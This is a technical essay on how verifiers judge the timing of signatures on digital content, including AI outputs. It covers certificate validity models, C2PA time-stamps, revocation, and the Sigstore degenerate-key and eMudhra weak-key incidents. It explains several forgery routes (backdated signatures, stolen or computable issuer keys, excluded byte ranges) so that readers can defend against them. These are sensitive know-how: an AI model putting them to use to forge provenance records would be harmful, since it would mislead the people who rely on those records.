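A verifier may reject an old answer because a certificate has expired, even if the customer holds every key and certificate behind it. Sigstore's certificates last ten minutes and some under C2PA's list last a year, but a court or a historian may want to check a picture decades after a model made it. A signature made years ago looks the same as one made yesterday with an old key, so a verifier needs evidence of when the operator signed and a rule for which date to compare with each certificate.

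### Three rules for comparing dates

In *Validity Models of Electronic Signatures and Their Enforcement in Practice*, Baier and Karatsiolis (2010) identified three such rules in standards and other public documents and were the first to define them formally. They point out that whether a key belongs to the signer depends on which of these validity models the verifier applies.

The certificates are numbered from 1, just below the root, to *n*, which names the operator's key. Certificate *i* is valid from *a*<sub>*i*</sub> to *b*<sub>*i*</sub>, and its issuer signed it on date *u*<sub>*i*</sub>. The operator signs the record on date *t*, and the verifier checks it on date *v*.

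| Model | In words | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Every certificate is valid on the day of the check | *a*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *v* ≤ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for every *i* |
| Hybrid | Every certificate was valid on the day the operator signed the record | *a*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for every *i* |
| Chain | Each certificate was valid on the day its holder used it to sign the next link | *a*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *b*<sub>*n*</sub>, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>*i*+1</sub> ≤ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for every *i* below *n* |

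Cooper's path validation procedure follows the shell model without naming it, as a correspondent of Josefsson pointed out in *Is gnutls using the shell model or the chain model* (2008). The shell model works well for web browsing, where a browser only has to check whether a site's certificate is valid now, but poorly for archives.

Software that checks signed documents may offer a choice of validation model. HARICA's *Enum Class ValidationModel* documents such a setting in DSS, a library for checking European electronic signatures. The options include the chain and hybrid models. Two verifiers with the same roots and the same file can therefore return opposite results if they are set to different models.

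### The example chain in 2031 and 2035

Suppose the newspaper checks Acme's harbour picture again on 1 March 2035. Acme signed it on 1 March 2027 with a certificate that expired on 2 May 2027, and Issuer A's certificate expired on 1 January 2031.

On 1 December 2030, Issuer A gives Acme another 90-day certificate, which expires on 1 March 2031. Acme uses it to sign a second record on 1 February 2031, a month after Issuer A's own certificate has expired, and a customer checks the record the same day.

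| Model | Harbour picture, checked in 2035 | Record of 1 February 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Fails, because both certificates have expired | Fails, because Issuer A's certificate has expired |
| Hybrid | Passes, because both were valid on 1 March 2027 | Fails, because Issuer A's certificate had expired before Acme signed |
| Chain | Passes, because Issuer A's was valid when it certified Acme's key, and Acme's when it signed | Passes, because Issuer A's certificate was valid on 1 December 2030 and Acme's on 1 February 2031 |

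The chain model seems fairest to Acme, which did nothing wrong on 1 February, but it gives more power to anyone who steals an expired issuer key. Suppose a thief gets Issuer A's key in 2033. He creates a certificate in Acme's name that runs from 1 December 2030 to 2040, signs a false record, and obtains a genuine time-stamp for 2033. The record passes under the chain model, because the only evidence of when the certificate was issued is a date the thief chose. The verifier would need independent evidence of the issuing date, such as an entry in a public certificate log. The hybrid model rejects the record because Issuer A's certificate had expired by 2033.

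An issuer can also avoid the awkward case by never signing a certificate that expires after its own. Issuer A would issue its last 90-day certificates on 3 October 2030 and use a new issuer certificate from then on. If issuers do this, the hybrid model has no downside for honest operators, which makes it the better choice for AI outputs.

Both the hybrid and the chain model need a value for *t* that a thief with Acme's key can't choose.

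### How C2PA chooses the date

C2PA's rules amount to the hybrid model for a record with a good time-stamp and the shell model for a record without one. Google's (2026) verification code for C2PA records likewise checks the signer's certificate chain as of the stamped time if it finds a trusted time-stamp, and as of the present time otherwise.

C2PA changed what the time stamp covers in version 2.1, released in September 2024. In the old format, the time-stamp authority stamped a hash of the claim, the same data that the operator signs. In the new format, it stamps a hash of the finished signature.

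The old format let a forger backdate a signature. On 1 March 2027 he could write a false claim, pair it with Acme's public certificate and get a genuine time-stamp for it. If he stole Acme's expired key a year later, he could sign the claim then, and the record would pass because the stamp showed March 2027. The new format prevents this because the authority stamps the signature, which didn't exist in March 2027. The RFC Editor publishes a general specification for time-stamps of this sort, whose main purpose is to let people check signatures after the certificate has expired, including signatures from very short-lived certificates. The specification includes a warning that its two modes of use differ in security.

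Signers are no longer allowed to create stamps in the old format, but verifiers must still process them, so someone planning the forgery above would choose that format.

Under version 2.3, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), a verifier handles a stamp inside a record in roughly this order:

1. It confirms that there is exactly one stamp. Earlier versions allowed several.
2. It checks the stamp's own signature, and that C2PA still accepts the algorithms.
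3. It compares the hash in the stamp with the claim (old format) or the signature (new format).
4. It traces the time-stamp authority's certificate to an entry on the list of time-stamp services, or to another anchor it holds for that purpose.
5. It tests the stamped time against the dates of the authority's certificate and every issuer above it.
6. It tests the stamped time against the dates of Acme's certificate and every issuer above that.

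If the stamp fails any of the first five steps, the verifier ignores it and tests Acme's chain against the present date. A picture with a damaged stamp therefore still passes on 10 March 2027, but fails from 2 May onwards. If the stamp is sound but its time falls outside the validity period of Acme's certificate, the verifier rejects the record at once. This can happen to an honest operator with a genuine signature, for example if Acme signs at ten minutes to midnight on the certificate's last day and the stamp comes back fifteen minutes later.

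C2PA also lets a signer state when it signed. A verifier may compare that time with the certificate and the time stamp, but the result is only informational and can't make a failed record valid.

Someone who signs a picture offline can add a time stamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired by then. The stamp goes in an update manifest, a further signed record that leaves the picture unchanged. The verifier looks for this later stamp only if the original record has no stamp or has one that fails.

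### Stamps from an authority whose own certificate has ended

In step 5, the verifier checks the authority's certificate against a time that the authority itself supplied. C2PA deliberately allows this so that stamps remain valid after the authority's certificate expires, and describes it as a special type of trust that it extends only to time-stamp authorities.

A thief who has both Acme's old signing key and Authority T's key can backdate a forged picture, even after Authority T's certificate expires. If he steals Authority T's key in 2040, for example, he can issue a token dated 1 March 2027, and the verifier will find that the certificate was valid on that day.

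Revoking Authority T's certificate would help only if verifiers checked for revocation. Versions 2.2 and 2.3 of the C2PA standard don't require anyone to check whether an issuer has revoked a time-stamp authority's certificate, either at signing or at validation, though verifiers can still choose to check.

Another project has treated a similar omission as a defect. *notation-go* is a signing library from the Notary Project, whose users mostly sign software containers. The security company Quarkslab audited the library's time-stamp feature and found that it did not check for revocation when obtaining a stamp. According to CVELogic's *notation-go's timestamp signature generation lacks certificate revocation check*, an attacker who intercepted the connection could have supplied a stamp from a revoked or compromised certificate, and the library would have stored it. The advisory mentions denial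 of service as a possible result, which is milder than forgery. The signer would be left with a stamp that a stricter verifier later rejects.

### Renewing time-stamps in long archives

C2PA writes that its manifests "can be validated indefinitely", whatever later happens to the certificates behind them. That is a fair description for the next few years but an overstatement over decades, because a time stamp is itself a signature, and its key may leak or its algorithm may weaken. C2PA's verifiers ignore a time stamp whose algorithm is no longer on C2PA's lists of allowed and deprecated algorithms. If C2PA removed an algorithm from both lists in 2040, a verifier would then check the certificate of every record with such a stamp against the current date, and reject the record because its certificate had expired.

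Archivists deal with this by stamping the stamp. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007 for what it calls evidence records, describes one method, and ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has defined archive time-stamps for several formats of signed document. Applied to the harbour picture, the idea is as follows. In 2027 Authority T issues a token over the signature *s*:

*τ*<sub>1</sub> = Stamp<sub>T</sub>(*H*(*s*)).

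In 2036, while people still trust *τ*<sub>1</sub>, the newspaper's archive collects the picture *m*, the record *r*, the signature, the old token, and the certificates and revocation information *e* needed to check them. It sends a hash of the whole bundle to a different authority, U:

*τ*<sub>2</sub> = Stamp<sub>U</sub>(*H*′(*m* ‖ *r* ‖ *s* ‖ *τ*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *e*)),

where *H*′ may be a newer hash function. In 2050 a verifier checks *τ*<sub>2</sub> by the standards of 2050, *τ*<sub>1</sub> by those of 2036, and Acme's certificate by those of 2027. The thief who steals Authority T's key in 2040 can still produce a token dated 2027. He can't produce a token from Authority U showing that his forgery existed in 2036, unless he has that authority's key as well.

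The work of renewing a timestamp depends on what is weakening. If only the authority's key or signature algorithm is in doubt, RFC 4998 lets the archive timestamp the old token without reading the picture again. If the hash function is weakening, the archive must reread and rehash every file before anyone can construct a second file with the same old hash. The archive can arrange a batch of files in a Merkle tree and get one timestamp for all of them. Rehashing a million four-megabyte pictures means reading four terabytes, which is a modest job for a newspaper if it starts in time.

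How often to renew is a matter of judgement. *S 2.265 Proper use of digital signatures in archiving*, part of an IT-security manual, recommends that archives repeat the signature every five years as a precaution. It also recommends storing signed files with error correction, because verification fails if a single bit of the document or signature changes. An archive can't repeat Acme's signature without Acme's key, and Acme may have closed by then, but anyone can buy a new time-stamp.

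C2PA briefly had something close to an archive stamp. Version 2.1 introduced a time-stamp manifest, signed by the time-stamp authority, which C2PA compares to the document time-stamps in PDF files. Version 2.2 replaced it with stamps inside update manifests, but these stamps don't renew old ones. If Authority T's token has become unacceptable by 2036 and the archive adds a new token for Acme's signature, the verifier will use the 2036 date instead of the 2027 date, find Acme's certificate long expired, and reject the record.

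The archive could instead validate the picture while the old token is still good and sign an update manifest that includes the result. C2PA lets a later verifier accept that 2036 result after comparing one hash, if it trusts the archive. An evidence record kept with the file would let the verifier repeat the check.

### The Sigstore certificate that outlived its ten minutes

Sigstore depends on time evidence even more than C2PA does, because almost everyone who checks a Sigstore signature does so after its ten-minute certificate has expired. According to Debian's *tsa-policy.md*, a policy for Sigstore's time-stamp authority, a time stamp on a signature proves that it was made while the signer's certificate was valid. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard disclosed a case in which a signature was made while the certificate was valid, but this gave no protection.

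The fault involved Ed25519, a common signature algorithm. An Ed25519 public key is a point *A* on a particular curve, and a signature has two parts, *R* and *S*. The verifier checks whether

*S* · *B* = *R* + *h* · *A*,

where *B* is a fixed point that everybody uses and *h* is a hash of *R*, *A* and the message. The message enters the equation only through *h*. Sigstore accepted as a public key the curve's identity point, which behaves like zero in addition. With that key, *h* · *A* is zero whatever *h* may be, the message drops out, and one fixed 64-byte signature passes for every message that anyone could ever write.

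An attacker with a stolen login token could get a certificate that linked this degenerate key to the victim's account, because the fixed signature also passed Fulcio's test that the applicant holds the private key. The attacker then needed only one genuine time-stamp within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The time-stamp covered the signature, and the same signature was valid for every file, including files that didn't exist yet. The attacker could therefore publish new software in the victim's name indefinitely.

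Chainguard stresses that neither part was broken on its own, so reviewers of each would understandably have passed it. Someone who chooses a degenerate key normally harms only himself, since anybody can then sign in his name. Timestamping the signature instead of the file is also normal practice, and C2PA adopted it for good reasons. The practice assumes that a signature belongs to one message. Sigstore's certificate authority and verifiers relied on that assumption without rejecting the keys for which it is false.

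Closing the victim's stolen login would not have stopped the attacker, though it normally does so within ten minutes. Deleting the private key would not have helped either, because anyone could have signed as the victim by copying the attacker's certificate, signature and stamp from a published package. The victim's best chance would have been to notice a single strange certificate in Fulcio's public log.

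The older arrangement, in which Rekor supplied the time, should have resisted this attack. Rekor's usual entry for a signed file includes the file's hash, so a new file would have needed a new entry with a new time. Sigstore had good reasons to separate timestamping from the log, but afterward the dated evidence no longer included any reference to the file.

Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released coordinated fixes for its Go, Rust and Python software the same day. Verifiers need fixing as well as the certificate authority, Fulcio. If Fulcio refuses degenerate keys, nobody can get a new certificate for one, but any certificates it had already issued for such keys would still work in an unpatched verifier.

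Chainguard found the flaw with a testing system in which AI models probe running software. The system repeats each suspected attack on a clean machine, and engineers review the result before telling the maintainers. Chainguard says conventional tools that examine one project at a time would have missed the flaw because it arose between components.

Two simpler mistakes with dates in Sigstore's software became known in the same year. OSV's *sigstore-go fails to check signature timestamps against a signing key's validity period* (2026) describes CVE-2026-54787, which affected the Go library before version 1.2.1. Some users manage their own long-lived key without a certificate and set the dates when it becomes valid and expires. The library did not check that the signing time fell between those dates, so someone who stole an expired key could still sign files that the library accepted.

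The other, CVE-2026-48816, concerned Sigstore's JavaScript library. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48816* explains that the library used the time in a log entry to judge whether the certificate had been valid. In one format, a file could include proof that the entry was in the log but lack the log's signature over the time, so whoever supplied the file could choose the date. The suggested fix is to count a time only if a signature covers it, and otherwise to require another signed source, such as a time-stamp token. The advisory rates the severity as medium. An attacker would still need a key whose certificate had expired, but the date check exists to stop the use of such keys.

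### A picture that changed after its time-stamp

Sigstore's time-stamp was tied to a signature that matched any file. Buchanan reached a similar result with C2PA in October 2026 using an ordinary signature, because the signed record contained nothing about the picture. He photographed a real lottery ticket, signed and time-stamped the file hours before the EuroMillions draw on 28 August, and edited in the winning numbers after the draw. The photograph he published still had a valid C2PA signature and a valid time-stamp.

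The time-stamp authority did its job. C2PA lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, and Buchanan excluded the whole file. The time stamp covered the signature and the signature covered the record, but the record's hash was computed from no data, so he could change any pixel without invalidating either signature.

C2PA can't simply abolish these exclusions, because the record usually sits inside the picture file, and a file can't contain a hash of itself. Some formats add complications, such as the small checksums in a PNG image that software has to correct after inserting the record. Neal Krawetz, a long-standing critic of C2PA, had warned in June 2025 that anyone could alter excluded bytes undetected. Buchanan added the case of a signer who deliberately excludes too much.

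Version 2.3 makes signers responsible for ensuring that changes to excluded data can't alter how software interprets the file. A dishonest signer will ignore that duty, so verifiers have to provide the protection. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* already required them to reject a file if an excluded range contained anything except the record, padding and certain metadata, so Buchanan is not quite right that nobody has done anything about the problem. The picture on a lottery ticket is none of these, so his file should have failed under that rule. Yet none of the verification tools he could find reported anything unusual, apparently because their makers had not enforced it.

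Buchanan proposes specifying, for each file format, exactly which bytes a signer may exclude, and requiring verifiers to enforce the list. That would be easier to implement than a general rule. Any programmer can detect a record that excludes an entire file, but deciding whether twenty excluded bytes are harmless or can change how the image looks takes detailed knowledge of the format.

Even full enforcement would leave some data unprotected. Since C2PA version 2.2, signers may exclude a picture's conventional metadata from protection, and a verifier reports extra exclusions as information, not as a failure. If the caption or date is in excluded metadata, someone can change it after the time-stamp is applied and the record will still be valid. A newspaper that reads the date from there, instead of from the signed record or the time-stamp, can be fooled without any attack on C2PA.

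An AI operator may be tempted to backdate a success. Acme could sign and timestamp an empty record in March, insert a correct forecast after an election in November, and present the file as proof that its model predicted the result. Acme wouldn't need a stolen key to do this, since its own key and certificate are genuine.

### What time evidence has to cover

| Case | What the time evidence covered | What somebody could add or change later |
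|---|---|---|
| C2PA's old stamp format | The claim | The signature |
| Sigstore's degenerate key | The signature | The file |
| Buchanan's lottery ticket | A signature on a record that omitted the image | The image |
| Sigstore's JavaScript library | Nothing, since no signature covered the time | The date |

A stamp over one hash of the output, the record, the signature and the signing certificate would have stopped the first three. A forger could not supply the signature later or move the stamp to another file, and Buchanan could not have edited his ticket. The time-stamp authority would still see only a hash, so the operator would reveal nothing extra. ETSI's archive stamps already cover most of this material. The verifier would still have to reject degenerate keys and unsigned times. If the record is inside the file, the verifier would also need a strict list of the bytes the hash may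 skip.

Correcting a caption would invalidate a stamp over the whole file, whereas C2PA's exclusions allow such changes. An operator could put the caption in a separate file, or sign the corrected version as a new record that refers to the old one. This is rarely a problem for text from a language model, because the signature is usually sent alongside the answer and the hash can cover every byte.

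### The time-stamp authority as a trusted party

After a certificate expires, the verifier relies on whoever supplied the signing time rather than on the issuer. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares a time-stamp authority to a notary. Both are independent, but a notary usually sees the person signing, whereas a time-stamp authority receives only a hash from a stranger. The authority can't forge Acme's signature by itself. But someone who obtained an old Acme key after its certificate expired could pass off new signatures as valid only if the authority backdated their time stamps. On a Pixel 10, the phone's own protected clock supplies the time instead.

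Adams and colleagues suggested adding a second stamp from a different authority as a defence, but this currently does little for C2PA records. A record is allowed only one stamp. Update manifests can add more, but the verifier tries them one at a time and should ignore the rest once one passes. A thief therefore needs to corrupt only one authority, and the verifier would never compare the false stamp with an honest one that has a later date. A newspaper worried about this could set its own stricter rule and require stamps from two authorities that agree to within, say, an hour.

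A public log would make backdating visible. If Authority T had to enter every token in an append-only log soon after issuing it, a token that a thief made in 2040 and dated 2027 would be missing from the log or appear among the 2040 entries. As with Sigstore, this would help only if verifiers demanded proof of inclusion and outsiders monitored the log.

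## Can a compromised issuer be withdrawn in time?

A reliable time-stamp shows when someone used Acme's key, but not whether that person had stolen it. It also doesn't help if a thief has used Issuer A's stolen key to certify a new key in Acme's name. Root R's keepers can revoke Issuer A within minutes of hearing about the theft, but the newspaper can still accept the thief's forgeries until its own verifier receives the revocation, and some software never receives it.

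### How news of a revocation travels

| Method | How a verifier learns of the withdrawal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | It downloads a signed list of revoked serial numbers | The list may be long and some days old |
| Online OCSP | It asks the authority about one certificate | The authority sees who is asking, and an attacker may block the question |
| Stored OCSP answer | It reads an answer that the signer fetched and put in the record | The answer gives the status only on the day the authority produced it |
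| Pushed block list | The maker of the verifier sends it a list of bad keys or certificates | Only that maker's users benefit |
| Removal of the root | It installs an update that omits the root | Every honest certificate under that root fails too |

A revocation list or OCSP response about Issuer A has to come from Root R. A thief with Issuer A's key can certify a key for a fake OCSP service and use it to sign a response saying that his forged Acme certificate is good. The newspaper's verifier should therefore check Issuer A's status with Root R before relying on anything Issuer A reports about Acme.

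A software maker can block a key without waiting for any authority. Google sends such blocks to Chrome in a list called CRLSet, and Mozilla sends them to Firefox in one called OneCRL. Both browsers apply them without an update or a restart. Google (2015) used a CRLSet when CNNIC, a Chinese authority, had given issuing power to an organisation that Google considered unfit. The block protected users while Google and CNNIC investigated together, after which Google decided to drop CNNIC's root as well.

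Removing a root is the last resort, and DigiNotar is the best-known example. In July 2011, intruders at this Dutch authority issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. It had missed the Google certificate, which became public at the end of August. Nobody could list everything the intruders had issued, so browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company went bankrupt in September.

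### C2PA's preference for stored answers

C2PA asks the signer to fetch an OCSP response when signing and store it in the record. It does not allow revocation lists. It leaves the verifier's maker to decide whether to make OCSP queries online, because a query can reveal what someone is viewing. Since version 2.2, C2PA has also let a signer add revocation information later, in an update manifest.

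A question about a certificate reveals more when fewer outputs share that certificate. If Acme signs a million pictures a day with one key, Issuer A learns only that someone at a certain internet address opened one of them. But a Pixel 10 uses a new key for every photograph, so a question about one of its certificates would point to a single photograph.

Website authorities, by contrast, have moved away from OCSP and back towards revocation lists. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree rules for web certificates, used to require OCSP. According to the reference article *Online Certificate Status Protocol*, the Forum dropped that requirement in August 2023 and made revocation lists compulsory again. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, then announced that it would end its OCSP service, citing privacy and simpler operations.

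In December 2024, Reed asked Adobe's Leonard Rosenthol on a mailing list why the Forum had gone back to lists if answers fetched in advance solve the privacy problem. One good reason is that an attacker can leave the answer out. A browser that receives no stored answer can't tell whether the website never supplies one or an attacker has removed it, so it must either reject many legitimate sites or let the attacker through. A list that the browser has already downloaded covers every site, whatever the site sends.

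C2PA has the same difficulty because it makes fetching a certificate's revocation status at signing optional. A thief who signs with Acme's key after its revocation can leave the status out, and a verifier that doesn't check online will accept the forgery. Stored status responses help honest signers show that their certificates were good, but they stop thieves only if verifiers require them.

C2PA still has a reason to prefer OCSP responses. A browser needs to know whether a certificate is good today, but someone who opens the harbour picture in 2035 needs to know whether Acme's was good in 2027. Authorities may drop expired certificates from their revocation lists, so the 2035 list would be of little use. The IETF has not abandoned OCSP either. *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*, by Ito, Wilson and colleagues, sets out a version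 that uses less bandwidth and processing.

### A picture signed before the revocation

Suppose Issuer A revokes Acme's certificate on 10 April 2027 because someone copied the key that morning. On 20 April, the newspaper opens the harbour picture, which Acme signed on 1 March.

| What the record contains | What the verifier does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A time-stamp and a stored answer of "good", both from 1 March | Compares the two dates | Accepts the picture |
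| A time-stamp only | Doesn't ask about revocation | Accepts the picture, but would also accept a forgery from 15 April |
| A time-stamp only | Asks online and learns that Issuer A revoked the certificate on 10 April | Should accept the picture if it compares dates, but may not |
| A stored answer only | Finds no trusted date for the signature | Can't rely on the answer, because a thief could attach it to a later signature |

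In the third row, Acme signed the picture 40 days before the revocation, and an OCSP answer about a revoked certificate includes the revocation date. The picture should therefore pass under Adams and colleagues' rule and C2PA's promise of indefinite validation. Under version 2.2, however, it may fail even if the verifier later fetches that answer. C2PA has since published versions 2.3 and 2.4 but requires a verifier to support only one version, so Acme can't assume that every verifier will apply the same rule.

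Acme's safest course is to store an answer in every record. It can reuse one answer for all the pictures it signs until that answer goes out of date. The stored answer also preserves evidence that might otherwise disappear. Issuer A promises to maintain status information only until the certificate expires on 2 May 2027, so a reader who asks in 2035 may get no useful reply.

Reusing answers leaves a small gap after a certificate is revoked. If an answer from 1 March is valid for four days, and Issuer A revokes the certificate on 3 March, a thief can still attach the old answer to a forgery on 4 March. Issuers can narrow the gap by making answers expire sooner, but they then have to produce more of them.

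### When nobody knows the date of the theft

Operators often discover a key theft long afterwards and can't tell when it happened. Suppose an intruder copies Acme's key on 20 March, and Acme discovers this on 10 April. Acme doesn't know when the key was copied, only that it went into use on 1 February and has signed a million pictures a day since. Issuer A has to choose a revocation date, and verifiers will reject any signature time-stamped after it.

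| Date on the revocation | Forgeries that still pass | Honest pictures that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April, when Acme found out | Those from 20 March to 10 April | None |
| 20 March, the true date | None | 21 million |
| 1 February, the earliest possible date | None | 68 million |

Even if Acme back-dates the revocation to the true date of the break-in, verifiers will reject 21 million genuine pictures. Acme and the intruder used the same key during those three weeks, and a verifier can't tell their signatures apart. An even earlier date would ensure that verifiers reject every forgery, but they would also reject genuine pictures Acme signed before the intruder arrived, including the harbour picture of 1 March.

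A stored answer about a certificate's status can defeat a back-dated revocation. On 25 March Issuer A did not know about the theft, so it would have told anyone who asked, including the intruder, that the certificate was good. A verifier that relies on this answer will accept a forgery from that day along with Acme's own pictures. If it requests the current status instead, it will reject both the forgery and Acme's pictures from that day.

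Acme could sign its genuine pictures again with a new key if it had kept a list of their hashes where the intruder couldn't alter it. This works for files in Acme's own archive, but not for copies that other people already have.

### eMudhra's eight keys

In October 2026, browser makers and programmers had to withdraw eight issuers at once, all belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Six could certify websites and two could certify keys for signing software. The case does not involve signed AI outputs, but the certificates have the same format and the chains work the same way.

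All eight used an elliptic curve called P-384. The private key on such a curve is a number *d*, and the public key is the point

*Q* = *d* · *G*,

where *G* is a fixed point that everyone uses and *d* · *G* means adding *G* to itself until there are *d* copies. Going from *Q* back to *d* is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number, because there are roughly 10<sup>115</sup> possibilities. eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

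Each of these fits in a single byte. An attacker could compute 1 · *G*, 2 · *G*, 3 · *G* and so on, and stop when the result matched the public key in the certificate, after at most 255 steps. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes recovering all eight on a laptop in under a second. The certificates passed the usual checks on format and structure because points such as 4 · *G* are valid public keys.

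*Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's preliminary account of the 30 April 2025 mistake. eMudhra generated sound keys inside hardware security modules and planned to move them to data centres in the United States and Europe, because some customers wanted their data to stay in those regions. To rehearse the move, its script encrypted each key for transport, decrypted it and imported it again. The imported keys were weak but had the same labels as the originals, and staff used the weak keys by mistake when they requested certificates from eMudhra's root.

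They also sent the requests to Sectigo, a larger authority, which certified the same keys under its own root in May 2025. This practice, called cross-signing, lets verifiers that trust either root accept the issuer. As a result, the eight bad keys had 16 certificates. If eMudhra revoked its eight, a verifier could still trust the same keys through Sectigo's.

A hardware module prevents people from copying a private key, but it doesn't protect a key they can calculate. Sectigo or eMudhra could have caught the fault by comparing each public key with the first few hundred multiples of *G*, which takes milliseconds.

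There may have been an earlier warning. Mozilla's *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026), the public record of the incident, links to *eMudhra*, a Mozilla entry from the year before about revocation lists with invalid signatures. Two keys with the same label could cause such a fault if the software signed a list with the sound key while the certificate contained the weak one, but invalid signatures can have other causes.

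### The order of action

On Saturday 17 October 2026, a researcher who goes by Wayne reported the keys to the browser makers. As proof, he had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), the report reached the Chrome team at 18:05 UTC. Keyfactor's *eMudhra CA Key Compromise* (2026) adds that Chrome blocked the keys in less than two hours. Google blocked hashes of the public keys instead of individual certificates, so the block also covered Sectigo's versions.

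Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Both browsers had protected their users by the time eMudhra revoked the certificates on 18 October, which it says was within 14 hours of learning of the problem.

Apple blocked the certificates on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Other organisations that maintain lists of roots got a private warning on 19 October, and Mozilla disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Mozilla also removed eMudhra's root from the list it shares with other software, although this would break some legitimate websites for users of that software until the sites got new certificates. Sectigo revoked its own certificates for the keys after the incident became public.

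The Go project, whose programming language many servers use, released two new versions on 20 October. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) explains that these versions added a block on the eight keys to Go's certificate-checking code. A Go program contains its own copy of that code, so its developers had to rebuild and reinstall the program before the block took effect.

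The browser makers were impressively fast, but 535 days had passed since eMudhra made the keys. If Google had taken a week instead of two hours, the total exposure in Chrome would have grown by about 1%. Speed mattered slightly more than this comparison suggests, because after the announcement anyone who read the news could forge a certificate, whereas earlier an attacker had to think of testing an authority's key for a tiny value.

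### Programs outside the browsers

Helme explains that tools such as curl and programs in Python, Java or Go stayed exposed because most of them, by default, trust a file of roots on the computer's disk and don't check for revocation or consult public certificate logs. eMudhra's and Sectigo's revocations therefore didn't protect them. Many of these programs download and install software, often without checking a separate signature on it, so a forged website certificate could let an attacker run code on the machine.

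Even on a single computer, one program could reject a certificate from these issuers while another accepted it. Apple had blocked the issuers in macOS, but *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* points out that the built-in copy of curl used a separate file of roots that Apple had not updated. Patches for Ubuntu, Go and several Rust and Python packages were available when Jackson compiled his list, while those for Node.js and the PHP tool Composer were still pending.

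Developers whose software couldn't block a single issuer had to consider removing a whole root. Python's certifi maintainers removed eMudhra's roots on 19 October and later narrowed the removal, according to Keyfactor. Removing Sectigo's root would have closed the other path, but it would also have harmed Sectigo's customers, who had done nothing wrong.

Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026), summarised in Antipov's *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам* (2026), measured how far the repairs had spread. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, made about 50 million checks through the pages it uses to tell people from bots. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected the bad certificates. Android WebView, which displays web pages inside other apps, accepted them in about 30–40% of checks, and automated programs on large networks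 accepted them in over half. These percentages don't apply to all users, because the sample contained a far higher share of bots than ordinary internet traffic does. Repairs had spread quickly at first but then slowed.

In the week from 21 October, Cloudflare saw about 22,000 attempts to connect to servers using certificates from the bad keys. About two thirds went to test sites that people had set up to check their software, and most of the rest seemed to go to servers whose owners had made their own certificates. About 160 used certificates with other people's domain names. One forged certificate was dated less than an hour after the public announcement. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had intercepted traffic, though it would have been less likely to notice a carefully targeted attack.

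### What the certificate logs showed

Chrome accepts a website certificate only with proof that a public log has received it, so a certificate forged in secret wouldn't have worked against Chrome with its normal settings. Google found no certificates from the six website issuers in the logs. This was much better evidence than eMudhra could offer by itself.

The logs don't rule out a forged certificate. A forger could have deceived curl without logging anything, because curl wouldn't have checked for proof of logging. Chrome's rule covers only websites, so it offers no reassurance about the two issuers for software, which Microsoft's systems trusted. Monitors that search the logs for unexpected names wouldn't have found the weak keys, since the names in eMudhra's own certificates were correct.

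Back-dating the revocation would have been easy. The keys were unsafe from the day eMudhra made them, so the revocation should have carried that date. According to Keyfactor, eMudhra said the eight issuers had never certified a website or a software signer. If so, back-dating would not have invalidated any legitimate certificate. The date mattered most for software. Suppose a forger signed malware in August 2026 and got a genuine time-stamp. A verifier that compares the time-stamp with the revocation date would accept the malware if the revocation were dated 18 October 2026, but not if it were dated 30 April 2025.

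eMudhra had another root in Chrome, with no known fault. On 22 October the company announced that it would leave the global business of certifying websites, as Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports. It didn't satisfy Google about how it handled its other keys. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google set a cut-off. Chrome would keep accepting certificates under that root if a log had received them by the end of 16 November, and reject later ones.

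The date comes from the logs, so eMudhra can't avoid the cut-off by backdating a new certificate. The same method could limit the damage from a stolen issuer key, because a verifier could keep accepting certificates that a log had received before the earliest possible date of the theft. It wouldn't help with a stolen operator key, because the thief would use the operator's own certificate, which is already in the log.

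### What carries over to signed AI outputs

A forged picture would be easier to use than a forged website certificate. An attacker with a forged certificate usually still has to intercept somebody's connection to impersonate the website. Someone who could calculate Issuer A's private key would only have to certify a key in Acme's name, sign a false picture, get a time-stamp and post the picture online.

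Many programs that check AI outputs will also be more like curl than Chrome. A newspaper's publishing system might use an open-source library that was installed two years ago and, like the tools that accepted the Nikon forgeries, doesn't check for revocation by default. Verifiers need a block list that updates automatically and blocks issuers by key, so that a blocked issuer isn't still trusted through a cross-signed certificate.

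C2PA's trust list could do part of this job. C2PA can end Issuer A's entry alone if it listed that issuer, but if it listed only Root R, ending that entry also cuts off Root R's other issuers. That is a good reason to list issuers separately, even though it makes the list longer. If a key was stolen on a known date, an end date on the entry would work. For a key as weak as eMudhra's, C2PA would have to remove the entry entirely, because forgers could have obtained genuine time-stamps at any point before the end date.

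C2PA's verifiers also don't require proof that a certificate is in a public log, the evidence that reassured Chrome's users. After a theft from Issuer A, outsiders therefore couldn't count the false certificates, and the authority's own records might be incomplete, as DigiNotar's were.

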